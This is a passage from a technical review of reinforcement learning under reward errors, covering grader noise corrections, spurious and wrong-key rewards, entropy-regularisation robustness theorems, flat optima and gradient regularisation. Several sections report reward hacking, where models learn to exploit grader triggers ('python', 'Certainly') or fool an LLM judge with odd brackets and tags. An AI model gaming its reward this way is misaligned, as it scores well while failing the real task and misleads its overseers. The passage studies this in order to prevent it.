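With the rates used above, 0.2 and 0.3, a pass counts as 1.6 and a fail as −0.4. On average, a right answer earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they should. But the two possible rewards are now 2 apart instead of 1, so the variance caused by grading errors is four times as large.

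GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another does not change the normalised advantages. Corrections for GRPO therefore act after normalisation. Cai and colleagues developed two, one of which, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader wrongly failed answers in certain formats. With real graders, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

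Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried Wang and colleagues' correction on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The grader was a vision-language model that used only the instruction and the final screenshot to judge whether the agent had completed the task. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the grader's error rates and trained the agent with PPO on the rest, plus tasks from other collections. They measured success on a separate benchmark for each operating system.

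| Reward in training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Uncorrected, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Uncorrected, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training with the uncorrected grader improved performance on every benchmark, including OSWorld, although Sumyk and Kosovan conclude that it slightly reduced performance there. The correction added 5.1 points on average with a separate model for each system, but only 1.6 points with a single model for all systems. Sumyk and Kosovan do not report repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

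I also doubt that the larger gains come from removing bias. Within one operating system, the correction subtracts the same number from every final reward and divides by the same J, which leaves the best policy unchanged apart from a small effect of discounting. But it also changes the size of the rewards, which can affect PPO much as a different step size would. A fair comparison would tune the step size separately for the corrected and uncorrected rewards, or include an uncorrected reward multiplied by 1/J.

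### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some experiments seemed to show that the grader's accuracy hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. When Shao and colleagues instead used an answer key of incorrect answers, accuracy still rose by up to 24 points.

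Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is 0, it did not learn. These results fit Rad and colleagues' analysis, since the average J at 40% is still 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the analysis predicts only slower learning.

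The gains from random rewards are harder to reconcile with the analysis, because J is 0. Llama and OLMo2 models also improved little or got worse. Even for the Qwen model, the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the older test questions and its higher scores came from better recall. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations involve GRPO's clipping, which limits the size of updates, and the strength of the original model. In a survey from October 2026, Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

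### Training on truly wrong labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang challenged the result for incorrect answer keys. They examined 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled incorrect and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking software had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers and GPT-5 to compare them with the supposedly wrong ones. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge.

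They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, using the earlier study's settings where possible, and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. The tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the base model, so prior exposure to the questions cannot explain the difference on those two.

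Zhu and Kang write these differences with a percent sign but almost certainly mean percentage points. They describe the improvement found by Lv and colleagues, from 4.82% to 72.02%, as 67%, which matches the difference of 67.2 points. The relative increase would be about 1,400%.

The model trained on wrong answers did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. This suggests much of the earlier gain came from learning the expected format. The correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones explain a smaller part of the gain. Shao and colleagues' model came within about 5 points of a model trained on clean data, and the gap was 9 points after those correct answers were removed.

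Results were worse when the model had several attempts at each question. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right. For k above 1, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points below the original model, whereas training on correct answers raised the score. Training on wrong answers thus made the model less likely to solve some questions that the original model could sometimes solve. The model's choices also became less varied. Policy entropy, which measures how random those choices are, averaged 9% lower than during clean training.

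The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, none of five modified algorithms consistently recovered the loss, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang had supplied with the true error rate.

Zhu and Kang's last experiment used natural errors in BIRD, a widely used collection of Text2SQL tasks, which ask a model to turn an ordinary question into a database query. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. On separate test questions with corrected labels, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower (again, apparently percentage points). The experiment comes close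 to a direct test of whether reward errors in training harm performance on new tasks, because the errors were real and the test labels were clean. However, it used only one small training set, and the models went through it ten times, which gave them ample opportunity to learn individual errors.

None of this refutes the result for random rewards. They ignore the answer, so mistakes in an answer key cannot have produced their gains. Zhu and Kang tried random labels, replacing each answer in the key with an integer between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. But random labels differ from random rewards because they reward only the few answers that happen to match.

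J is close to 0 for random keys, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts drift rather than a large loss. The large loss may occur because the key is always a whole number, so guessing small integers is occasionally rewarded but a correct fraction never is. GRPO also gives a lucky match a large advantage, which is 3.9 if 1 answer in 16 passes. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

### Random errors and wrong answer keys

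Gupta and Joshi argue that the results conflict because the studies used different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang also object to random flips because practical graders usually apply fixed rules, so the same answer to the same question gets the same mark every time.

The distinction between fresh and fixed noise may explain why this matters, although that is an inference from separate experiments. Fresh errors mainly slow learning, as long as J is positive. A wrong answer key is fixed noise, and it also changes J for that question. A right answer never matches the key, so the true-positive rate is 0 and

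J = −(share of wrong answers that match the key)

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question whose answer key is wrong. Of these, 4 are right, 4 match the key and 8 are wrong in other ways. The false-positive rate is 4/12, so J is −0.33. GRPO gives the four matching answers an advantage of 1.73 and all the others, including the right ones, −0.58. If no answer matches the key, J is 0 and every advantage is zero. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) similarly distinguishes active labels, which the model's attempts can reach, from inactive ones. Labels taken from the model's mistakes are likely to be active.

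An average over all questions can hide the effect of wrong answer keys. If half the keys are wrong, a third of wrong answers match them, and grading is otherwise perfect, the true-positive rate is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0.17. The overall J is then 0.33, which looks safe, although the grader rewards the wrong answer on half the questions. This could also be why the forward correction failed, since it applies one error rate to all questions and so cannot adjust for individual wrong keys.

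Several results fit this explanation. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards for a whole group of answers to a question, exactly the wrong answers could be rewarded, as with a wrong key, but the error was redrawn the next time the question came up. Their model lost little accuracy at moderate flip rates. Zhu and Kang's model trained entirely on wrong keys peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct keys improved until about step 600. If the wrong keys had only slowed learning, accuracy should have kept rising.

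Fixed errors can also be harmless. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, some programming problems had incomplete tests that always passed certain faulty programs. Training on these problems inflated the reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. Correct programs still passed, so J stayed above 0 unless every faulty program passed too. This suggests that a fixed error does the most damage when it makes J negative for a question, as a wrong answer key can.

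The equation nevertheless predicts too much harm from wrong keys. Rad and colleagues' model fell to 0.16% accuracy with J at only −0.1, whereas Zhu and Kang's model, with every key wrong, still did slightly better than the original model on single attempts. This is probably because random errors with a negative J favour wrong programs on every problem, so the model learns a general tendency to fail. A wrong key favours one particular answer to one question, which need not affect others. The same model produced all the keys, so the harm on new questions may come from mistakes the keys share, such as skipping cases.

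Lv and colleagues' experiment could be a counterexample. Gupta and Joshi do not specify whether a question kept its flipped reward when it came up again. If it did, the model learned well even though wrong answers were consistently rewarded on 40% of questions. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and algorithms. A better test would be to train the same model in two ways, with the same wrong answers and the same overall share of wrong keys. In one, each question given a wrong key would keep it throughout training. In the other, the right or wrong key would be chosen at random each time a question came up. The explanation predicts that the model would do worse on held-out questions when the keys stay fixed.

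### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J can also change during training if the grader has a weakness that the model learns to exploit. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and every answer that contains a certain word, and 10% of the model's wrong answers contain that word at first. J starts at 0.9. On questions the model cannot solve, it gets a reward only when it uses the word, so GRPO makes the word more common. J falls to 0 once all wrong answers contain the word, because the grader then passes every answer.

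*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors on arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader passed any answer containing "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it passed any answer beginning with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the outcome, because both leave out the pattern of errors. This limits the usefulness of Rad and colleagues' advice to measure J early in training, since a high initial value may later fall.

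Plesner and colleagues may have seen something similar with a real grader. They replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, Qwen3 8B reached a validation score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was less precise, so a larger share of what it passed was wrong. They did only one run with each grader and did not establish whether the model had learned to exploit particular mistakes.

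### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Almost all these studies test models on new questions of the same type as those used in training. Zhu and Kang trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on others, and did the same with database queries. Plesner and colleagues also used graduate-level science questions, but for both training and testing. With one run per setting, the best scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

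The clearest sign of wider damage comes from Cai and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with uncorrected grading errors reduced its score on ARC-C, a multiple-choice test of school science, from 73.9 to 43.9. This 30-point loss is far larger than most of the losses on held-out mathematics questions. However, it is a single result for one small model, and it may partly reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. Other model families might also respond differently, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

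## Mathematical results on random policies, flat optima and reward errors

Flipped rewards harmed Llama-3.1-8B far more than Qwen2.5-7B, and the experiments alone do not show why. Mathematical work suggests two properties that could make an agent less sensitive. One is a random policy, which still gives other actions some probability when a faulty reward overrates one of them. The other is a flat optimum, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change the return. Researchers have proved guarantees for both, but these cover disturbances in a known environment. Extending them to unseen levels requires further assumptions.

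### One decision with an entropy bonus

Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a single decision, where the agent takes action a with probability π(a), it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

This is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often. An agent with entropy regularisation maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π)

where r(a) is the reward for action a and the entropy weight α sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

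Nothing in this objective refers to reward errors. But Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, used an older result about entropy to show that it equals a worst case over a set of rewards. They set α to 1, but the argument works for any positive α. Suppose an adversary chooses any probability distribution q over the actions and changes the reward for each action to

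r(a) − α log q(a)

The agent's expected reward becomes Σ π(a) r(a) − α Σ π(a) log q(a). The sum −Σ π(a) log q(a) is never smaller than the entropy H(π), and it equals H(π) when q = π. So the adversary lowers the expected reward most by choosing q = π, which leaves the agent with Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π). An agent that maximises this objective therefore gets the highest worst-case expected reward.

The adversary's set is a strange one, because −log q(a) is never negative and so no reward ever falls. The adversary does its damage by raising the rewards of rarely chosen actions more than those of common ones. To apply the result to ordinary errors, let d(a) be the true reward minus the observed reward. The same inequality then gives

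expected true reward ≥ Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) − α log Σ exp(−d(a)/α)

The last term depends only on the errors and α, so the guarantee holds for any error, though it may be too weak to be useful if the error is large.

### Two actions with swapped rewards

Suppose the true rewards are 1.0 for action A and 0.8 for action B, and the entropy weight is 0.5. The agent's action probabilities are proportional to exp(2.0) = 7.39 for A and exp(1.6) = 4.95 for B, so it takes A 60% of the time and earns 0.92 on average. A greedy agent always takes A and earns 1.00.

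Now suppose an error swaps the observed rewards. The greedy agent always takes B and earns a true reward of 0.80. The random policy takes B 60% of the time but still earns 0.88, slightly above the 0.87 that the inequality guarantees.

| Entropy weight | Chance of taking the action with the higher observed reward | True reward, no error | True reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
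| 0.1 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Very large | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Reward sensitivity, the difference between the last two columns, falls from 0.20 for the greedy agent to 0.04 at a weight of 0.5, and to zero when the agent ignores the rewards.

The randomness also lowers the agent's reward when the observed rewards are right. If swaps happen in a fraction e of cases, the greedy agent earns 1 − 0.2e on average and the random policy about 0.92 − 0.04e. The random policy does better only if e is above one half, meaning the observed order is wrong more often than right. Entropy regularisation therefore protects the agent against the worst case but lowers its average reward for most plausible error rates.

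Larger rewards weaken the protection. With rewards of 10 and 8 and an entropy weight of 0.5, the agent would take A 98% of the time.

### The theorem for many steps

The result extends to tasks with many steps. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, assume that the reward function is finite and that the policy gives every action some probability in every state. For a given policy, the adversary may choose any reward function r̃ that satisfies

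E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp(r(sₜ, a) − r̃(sₜ, a)) ] ≤ ε

where sₜ is the state at step t and the expectation is over the states that the policy visits. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The theorem holds that, for some positive ε, the lowest return the adversary can cause equals the entropy-regularised return. Strictly, the inequality for a single decision gives a lowest return of that amount minus ε, so the two are equal only at ε = 0. The difference is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best.

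The constraint limits the overall change to the reward, so the adversary can lower rewards a lot in a few states or a little in many. It chooses these changes knowing which states the policy visits, so the protection covers even errors concentrated in the states the agent visits most. But a designer would not choose this set of reward changes, and it is not guaranteed to include the errors of a real sensor or grader.

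Other ways of regularising a policy correspond to other sets. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the equivalence to a general class of concave regularisers, each of which determines the adversary's penalty for changing the reward. It also shows that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward. In the two-action example with a weight of 0.5, the adversary raises both rewards to 1.26, which makes the actions equally good, so no other policy can do better.

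Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus earned high returns on the original reward, but only the agent with the bonus did well on the worst-case reward. The test is close to circular because the worst-case reward is r − log π, and its expected value under the policy is reward plus entropy, which the agent with the bonus was trained to maximise. The result confirms that training worked, but it isn't independent evidence of robustness to the errors that reward designers make.

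Their other experiments changed the environment after training. In a simulated pushing task, an agent with the bonus learned many routes to the goal and often got past a new obstacle, while an agent without it always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the hole position that did the most harm. Both agents succeeded nearly every time after small shifts, only the agent with the bonus succeeded after shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither succeeded after larger shifts. The pushing experiment compared two algorithms that differ in more than the bonus, but another test varied only the entropy weight and moved the puck mid-episode. In that test, only the largest weight made the agent robust to large disturbances.

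These experiments used the correct reward, so they test a different kind of robustness. The theorem that covers changed dynamics also requires a different training reward: the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus a term for the randomness of the next state. The guarantee does not apply to training with an entropy bonus on the original reward.

### When the agent does not know which level it is in

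A random policy can be the best choice even if every reward is correct. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) argue that a limited set of training levels leaves an agent uncertain about the rules of a new one. Even if the agent sees the whole screen, it doesn't know which of the possible levels it is in, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which part of the state is hidden. They call this an epistemic POMDP because more training levels would reduce the uncertainty.

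Suppose an agent in a new maze reaches a junction. Its training implies an 80% chance that the exit is on the left and a 20% chance that it is on the right. After a wrong turn it comes back to the junction, and it has no memory of having been there. If it goes left with probability p, the average number of visits to the junction is

0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p)

A greedy agent always goes left, so in one maze out of five it never gets out. The best policy goes left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 visits on average to get out. Keshari's greedy agents that scored below random play may have got stuck the same way.

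Eysenbach and Levine (2019) solved the general form of this problem. An agent repeatedly attempts an unknown task until it succeeds, like a doctor trying one treatment after another without knowing the illness. If p(τ) is the probability that behaviour τ is the right one, the agent should choose τ with probability proportional to √p(τ). Entropy regularisation with a weight of 1 gives exactly this policy if the reward for τ is ½ log p(τ) and some policy can produce those probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on 10 problems with five possible choices and noisy rewards, and training converged to the best policy.

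As they acknowledge, the proof doesn't explain how to obtain such a reward. With an ordinary reward, the amount of randomness may be badly wrong. If the agent at the junction trained with rewards of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, an entropy weight of 1 would happen to give almost the ideal policy. A weight of 0.1 would make it go left 99.8% of the time and raise the average number of visits to about 82.

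The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the reward, such as whether the prize is at the north or south exit. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links reward uncertainty to varied behaviour in its title, but uncertainty alone does not make variety worthwhile. If the agent has one attempt and believes that north is right with probability 0.8, its best policy is always to go north. If it has two attempts, drawn independently from one policy, going north 80% of the time succeeds in 84% of cases, while always going north succeeds in 80%. Variety helps when one success among several attempts is enough, as with Pass@k.

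### Randomness and information

In the junction example, a random policy does much worse than one with memory. An agent that remembered its first choice would go left once and then right, so it would need only 1.2 visits on average and would always get the prize within two attempts. The random agent learns nothing from its first attempt, and randomness only keeps it from making the same choice forever.

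The entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities. An agent that has entered a corridor a thousand times gets the same bonus for choosing it at random as an agent that has never entered it. The bonus also does little to help an agent reach distant rewards. In a 10-step version of deep sea, the grid from the Behaviour Suite, random choices reach the main reward less than once in a thousand attempts.

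In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine questioned exploration as a justification for entropy regularisation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many papers on entropy regularisation train a random policy but evaluate a deterministic version of it. Exploration may lower reward sensitivity by collecting better evidence, but a theorem about entropy does not establish this. An agent could also explore thoroughly during training and still end with a nearly deterministic policy, which would have none of the protection that the theorem describes.

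### Flat optima

Plotting an agent's return against its network's parameters gives a surface called the return landscape. Training adjusts the parameters to reach a high point on this surface. Some high points are sharp peaks, where a small change to the parameters lowers the return a lot, and others are broad plateaus, or flat optima. In supervised learning, researchers have linked flat optima to smaller differences between training and test error.

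*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) connects the shape of this landscape to robustness. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026), Lee and Yoon assumed that the return stays constant for all parameters within some distance of the optimum, and related this flatness to robustness against changes in actions. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) summarises the result as also covering changes in states and rewards.

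For example, suppose a controller's action is its single parameter θ times a sensor reading of 2, and the return stays the same when θ changes by up to 0.05. Changing θ by 0.05 changes the action by 0.1, so the return must also stay the same when something else shifts the action by up to 0.1. In a network with many parameters, the derivative of the action with respect to the parameters takes the place of the sensor reading.

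Some reward errors have the same effect as a shifted action. If a miscalibrated sensor shifts the whole reward curve by 0.1, taking the usual action under the new reward is equivalent to taking an action 0.1 away under the old one. A flat optimum therefore protects against this error. This argument alone does not show that a flat optimum protects against an error like the flipped diamonds in the maze experiments, because no small change in the agent's actions is equivalent to changing a reward of 1 into −1.

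Entropy regularisation may lead to flatter optima. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier experiments in which it smoothed the landscape. They trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, using five entropy weights, including zero, and 10 agents per weight for each system. The agents were trained on accurate observations and tested on noisy ones. In the Lorenz system, which describes a simplified fluid flow, higher entropy weights tended to reduce the harm from noise. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, a more complex flow equation, higher weights helped up to a point, but the largest made agents less robust again.

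The entropy weight fell to zero in the first quarter of training, so all agents then had the same objective. The theorem about worst-case rewards applies to an agent that is still maximising the entropy bonus, so it does not explain the differences that remained. More plausibly, the early bonus had a lasting effect on where training ended. Measures of the network's weights and of how abruptly its policy changes with its parameters mostly followed the same pattern as robustness. But the link to flatness is indirect, because Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the return, and they disturbed the agents' observations rather than their rewards.

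### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues applied the idea to language models whose rewards are imperfect stand-ins for what the designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a reward by exploiting its inaccuracies. They suspected that it often happens at sharp peaks, for example when odd formatting causes a judge to accept a wrong answer. Their method, gradient regularisation, discourages steep slopes by maximising

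observed return − γ × (length of its gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty on each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference.

The theory concerns reward models trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. If a model assigns rewards R₁ and R₂ to two answers, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability s(R₁ − R₂), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The usual measure of its error is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the preferences people express.

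The argument assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that two answers a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the reward model gives such a pair rewards that differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues proved that the extra loss, compared with the true reward, is at least

2 (s(K) − s(Lδ))² × (probability that the policy produces such a pair)

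With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and a probability of 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.013. A second result shows that a flat optimum limits how often such pairs occur if the reward model is also smooth and the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a continuous action. Language models output discrete words, so neither result applies to them directly.

The bound shows that sharp differences imply errors, but a reward can also be wrong without them. For example, a grader that passes every answer containing a certain word creates a perfectly flat optimum once the model always uses that word, because every answer then gets the same reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour such optima, although they did not see this in their experiments.

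Their experiments on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, give a rough measure of reward sensitivity. They trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards from either a program that checks the final answer or a small language model acting as a judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5, but it made exploitable mistakes. The table shows accuracy on test questions, and its last column gives accuracy with the program minus accuracy with the judge.

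| Model size (parameters) | Method | Checking program | Judge | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 31.4 |
| 0.5 billion | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0 |
| 0.5 billion | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 |
| 1.5 billion | No regularisation | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 |
| 1.5 billion | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 |

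Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy whether the reward came from the checking program or the judge, and its accuracy fell the least when the judge replaced the program. Unlike the random policy in the two-action example, it did not give up accuracy under a good reward to protect against a bad one. Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the gradient grew as the model's true accuracy fell.

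This is fairly direct evidence that a training method can both reduce sensitivity to systematic errors and improve results on new questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two rewards also differ in scale. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 3.8 points, while the larger model's results have no reported spread.

Gradient regularisation also helped with learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training and then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of these comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with three reward models. Gradient regularisation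 had its largest advantage when the reward model was weak, but a variant of the KL penalty did slightly better with the most accurate one.

That variant, reference resets, regularly changes the KL penalty's point of comparison from the original model to the current one. In one summarisation experiment, the gradient shrank between resets, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss fell with it. This is some evidence for the theory, but three quantities falling together in one training run do not establish that flatness made the reward more accurate.

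Gradient regularisation helped even when grading was accurate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with it and 54.8% without it. On the hardest group of questions, the unregularised model rose from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3%, while the regularised model reached 16.2%. Grading errors probably do not explain this gain, so flatter optima may have benefits unrelated to reward robustness.

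### Flat-RLVR

GRPO tends to make a model's most common right answers more common and its rare ones rarer. The model then does better on a single attempt but may solve fewer questions when it has many attempts. Kim and colleagues' Flat-RLVR tries to prevent this by using sharpness-aware minimisation to look for flat optima. At regular intervals, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where even the worst small change to the parameters raises the loss only slightly.

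They proved that the method widens the gap between common and rare right answers no more than GRPO does, if the total effect of the flatness correction is at least as large as that of the terms their approximation leaves out. The conclusion follows almost directly from this condition, and the theorem does not establish when training will satisfy it.

The main experiments used two small models, trained on 7,500 maths problems and tested on five sets of competition problems. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO. Each cell gives the average Pass@1, followed by the average Pass@256.

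| Model | Algorithm | Standard version | Flat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6% / 64.8% | 15.2% / 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 16.3% / 65.2% | 16.3% / 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | CISPO | 15.7% / 65.5% | 15.6% / 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 6.5% / 48.4% | 6.5% / 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DAPO | 6.7% / 47.9% | 6.4% / 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CISPO | 6.7% / 47.4% | 6.6% / 48.7% |

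Pass@256 rose in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, and Pass@1 hardly changed. With three seeds each, most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference. For the Qwen model, GRPO lost 6.3% of questions that the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. The flat version lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

The benefit did not always make up for the loss from training. On basic programming problems, Pass@256 was 91.5% for the original model, 85.6% after GRPO and 89.6% after the flat version, whose Pass@1 was also 2.2 points lower than GRPO's.

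Kim and colleagues confirmed that their method found a flatter region. Small random changes to the parameters raised the loss by 0.06 on average after training with the flat version of GRPO, compared with 0.44 after training with ordinary GRPO. But the method also adjusts the gradients and varies the size of the perturbation with the difficulty of the question, so flatness may not explain the whole improvement.

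These experiments used ordinary rule-based grading without added errors, so they test whether flatness preserves variety, not whether it protects against wrong rewards. Repeating Zhu and Kang's training on wrong answer keys, this time with Flat-RLVR, would test whether flatter optima prevent the loss in Pass@k.

### From changed rewards to new levels

A guarantee against reward errors does not by itself imply anything about unseen levels. The entropy theorem concerns how badly a given policy can do if the reward changes. In a held-out maze, the policy's probabilities depend on how the network responds to images that were not in its training data. An agent could choose route A 60% of the time in every training maze and route B 99% of the time in a new one without contradicting the theorem.

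The two-route example from the beginning shows that the bonus may help little with fixed noise. With an entropy weight of 0.5, the memorising agent would take the better route in about 55% of training levels instead of 56%, and its true reward would still be about 0.91. The bonus makes each choice less extreme, but it doesn't combine evidence from different levels as the averaging agent does. Adding the bonus to the averaging agent after 100 levels would lower its reward from 0.98 to about 0.92. Entropy regularisation could still help a real network if it discouraged memorisation during training, but that effect would differ from the one in the theorem.

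Eysenbach and Levine point out that robustness concerns the worst case, while research on generalisation usually measures average performance in new environments. A policy can improve on one measure and get worse on the other, as in the two-action example.

A theorem that extends a guarantee to new levels would need to assume something about how they relate to the training levels. It might assume that each new level differs from some training level only by a reward change within the adversary's set, or that similar observations lead to similar action probabilities and similar rewards. Neither assumption would hold in a family of mazes where a small change to one wall reverses the best route.

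Flatness is more directly linked to generalisation, but only in the observed reward. Ackermann and colleagues expect a flat optimum to give similar observed rewards on training and test questions. If the grader makes the same systematic mistake on both, the model can have no generalisation gap in observed reward and still answer every question wrongly.

Flatness also depends on how the parameters represent the policy. In a network of ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but it changes how much a fixed-size disturbance to each weight affects the output. Two agents that behave identically in every level can therefore have different measured flatness, so a flatness score cannot by itself predict performance on new levels. Kim and colleagues note that standard sharpness-aware minimisation is sensitive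 to this rescaling, and they scaled the random changes in their flatness test to the size of the weights.

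## Tests of whether exploration improves performance on unseen levels

Some exploration methods, unlike entropy regularisation, direct the agent towards situations it knows little about. Several research groups have tested whether this raises returns on held-out levels. Their main experiments all used correct rewards with no added noise, so the results can support the claim that exploration helps generalisation, but they do not show how it affects reward sensitivity.

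### Two starting points in one grid

Jiang and colleagues began with a 5 by 5 grid, small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every move in every square. Without a neural network, nothing the agent learns about one square carries over to similar-looking squares. In training, the agent always starts in a corner four moves from the goal, along one edge. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. The agent receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other move, so the best possible return is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test.

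The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, which updates the value of each move from the reward and the best value in the next square. One version makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the move with the highest value. The other takes the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

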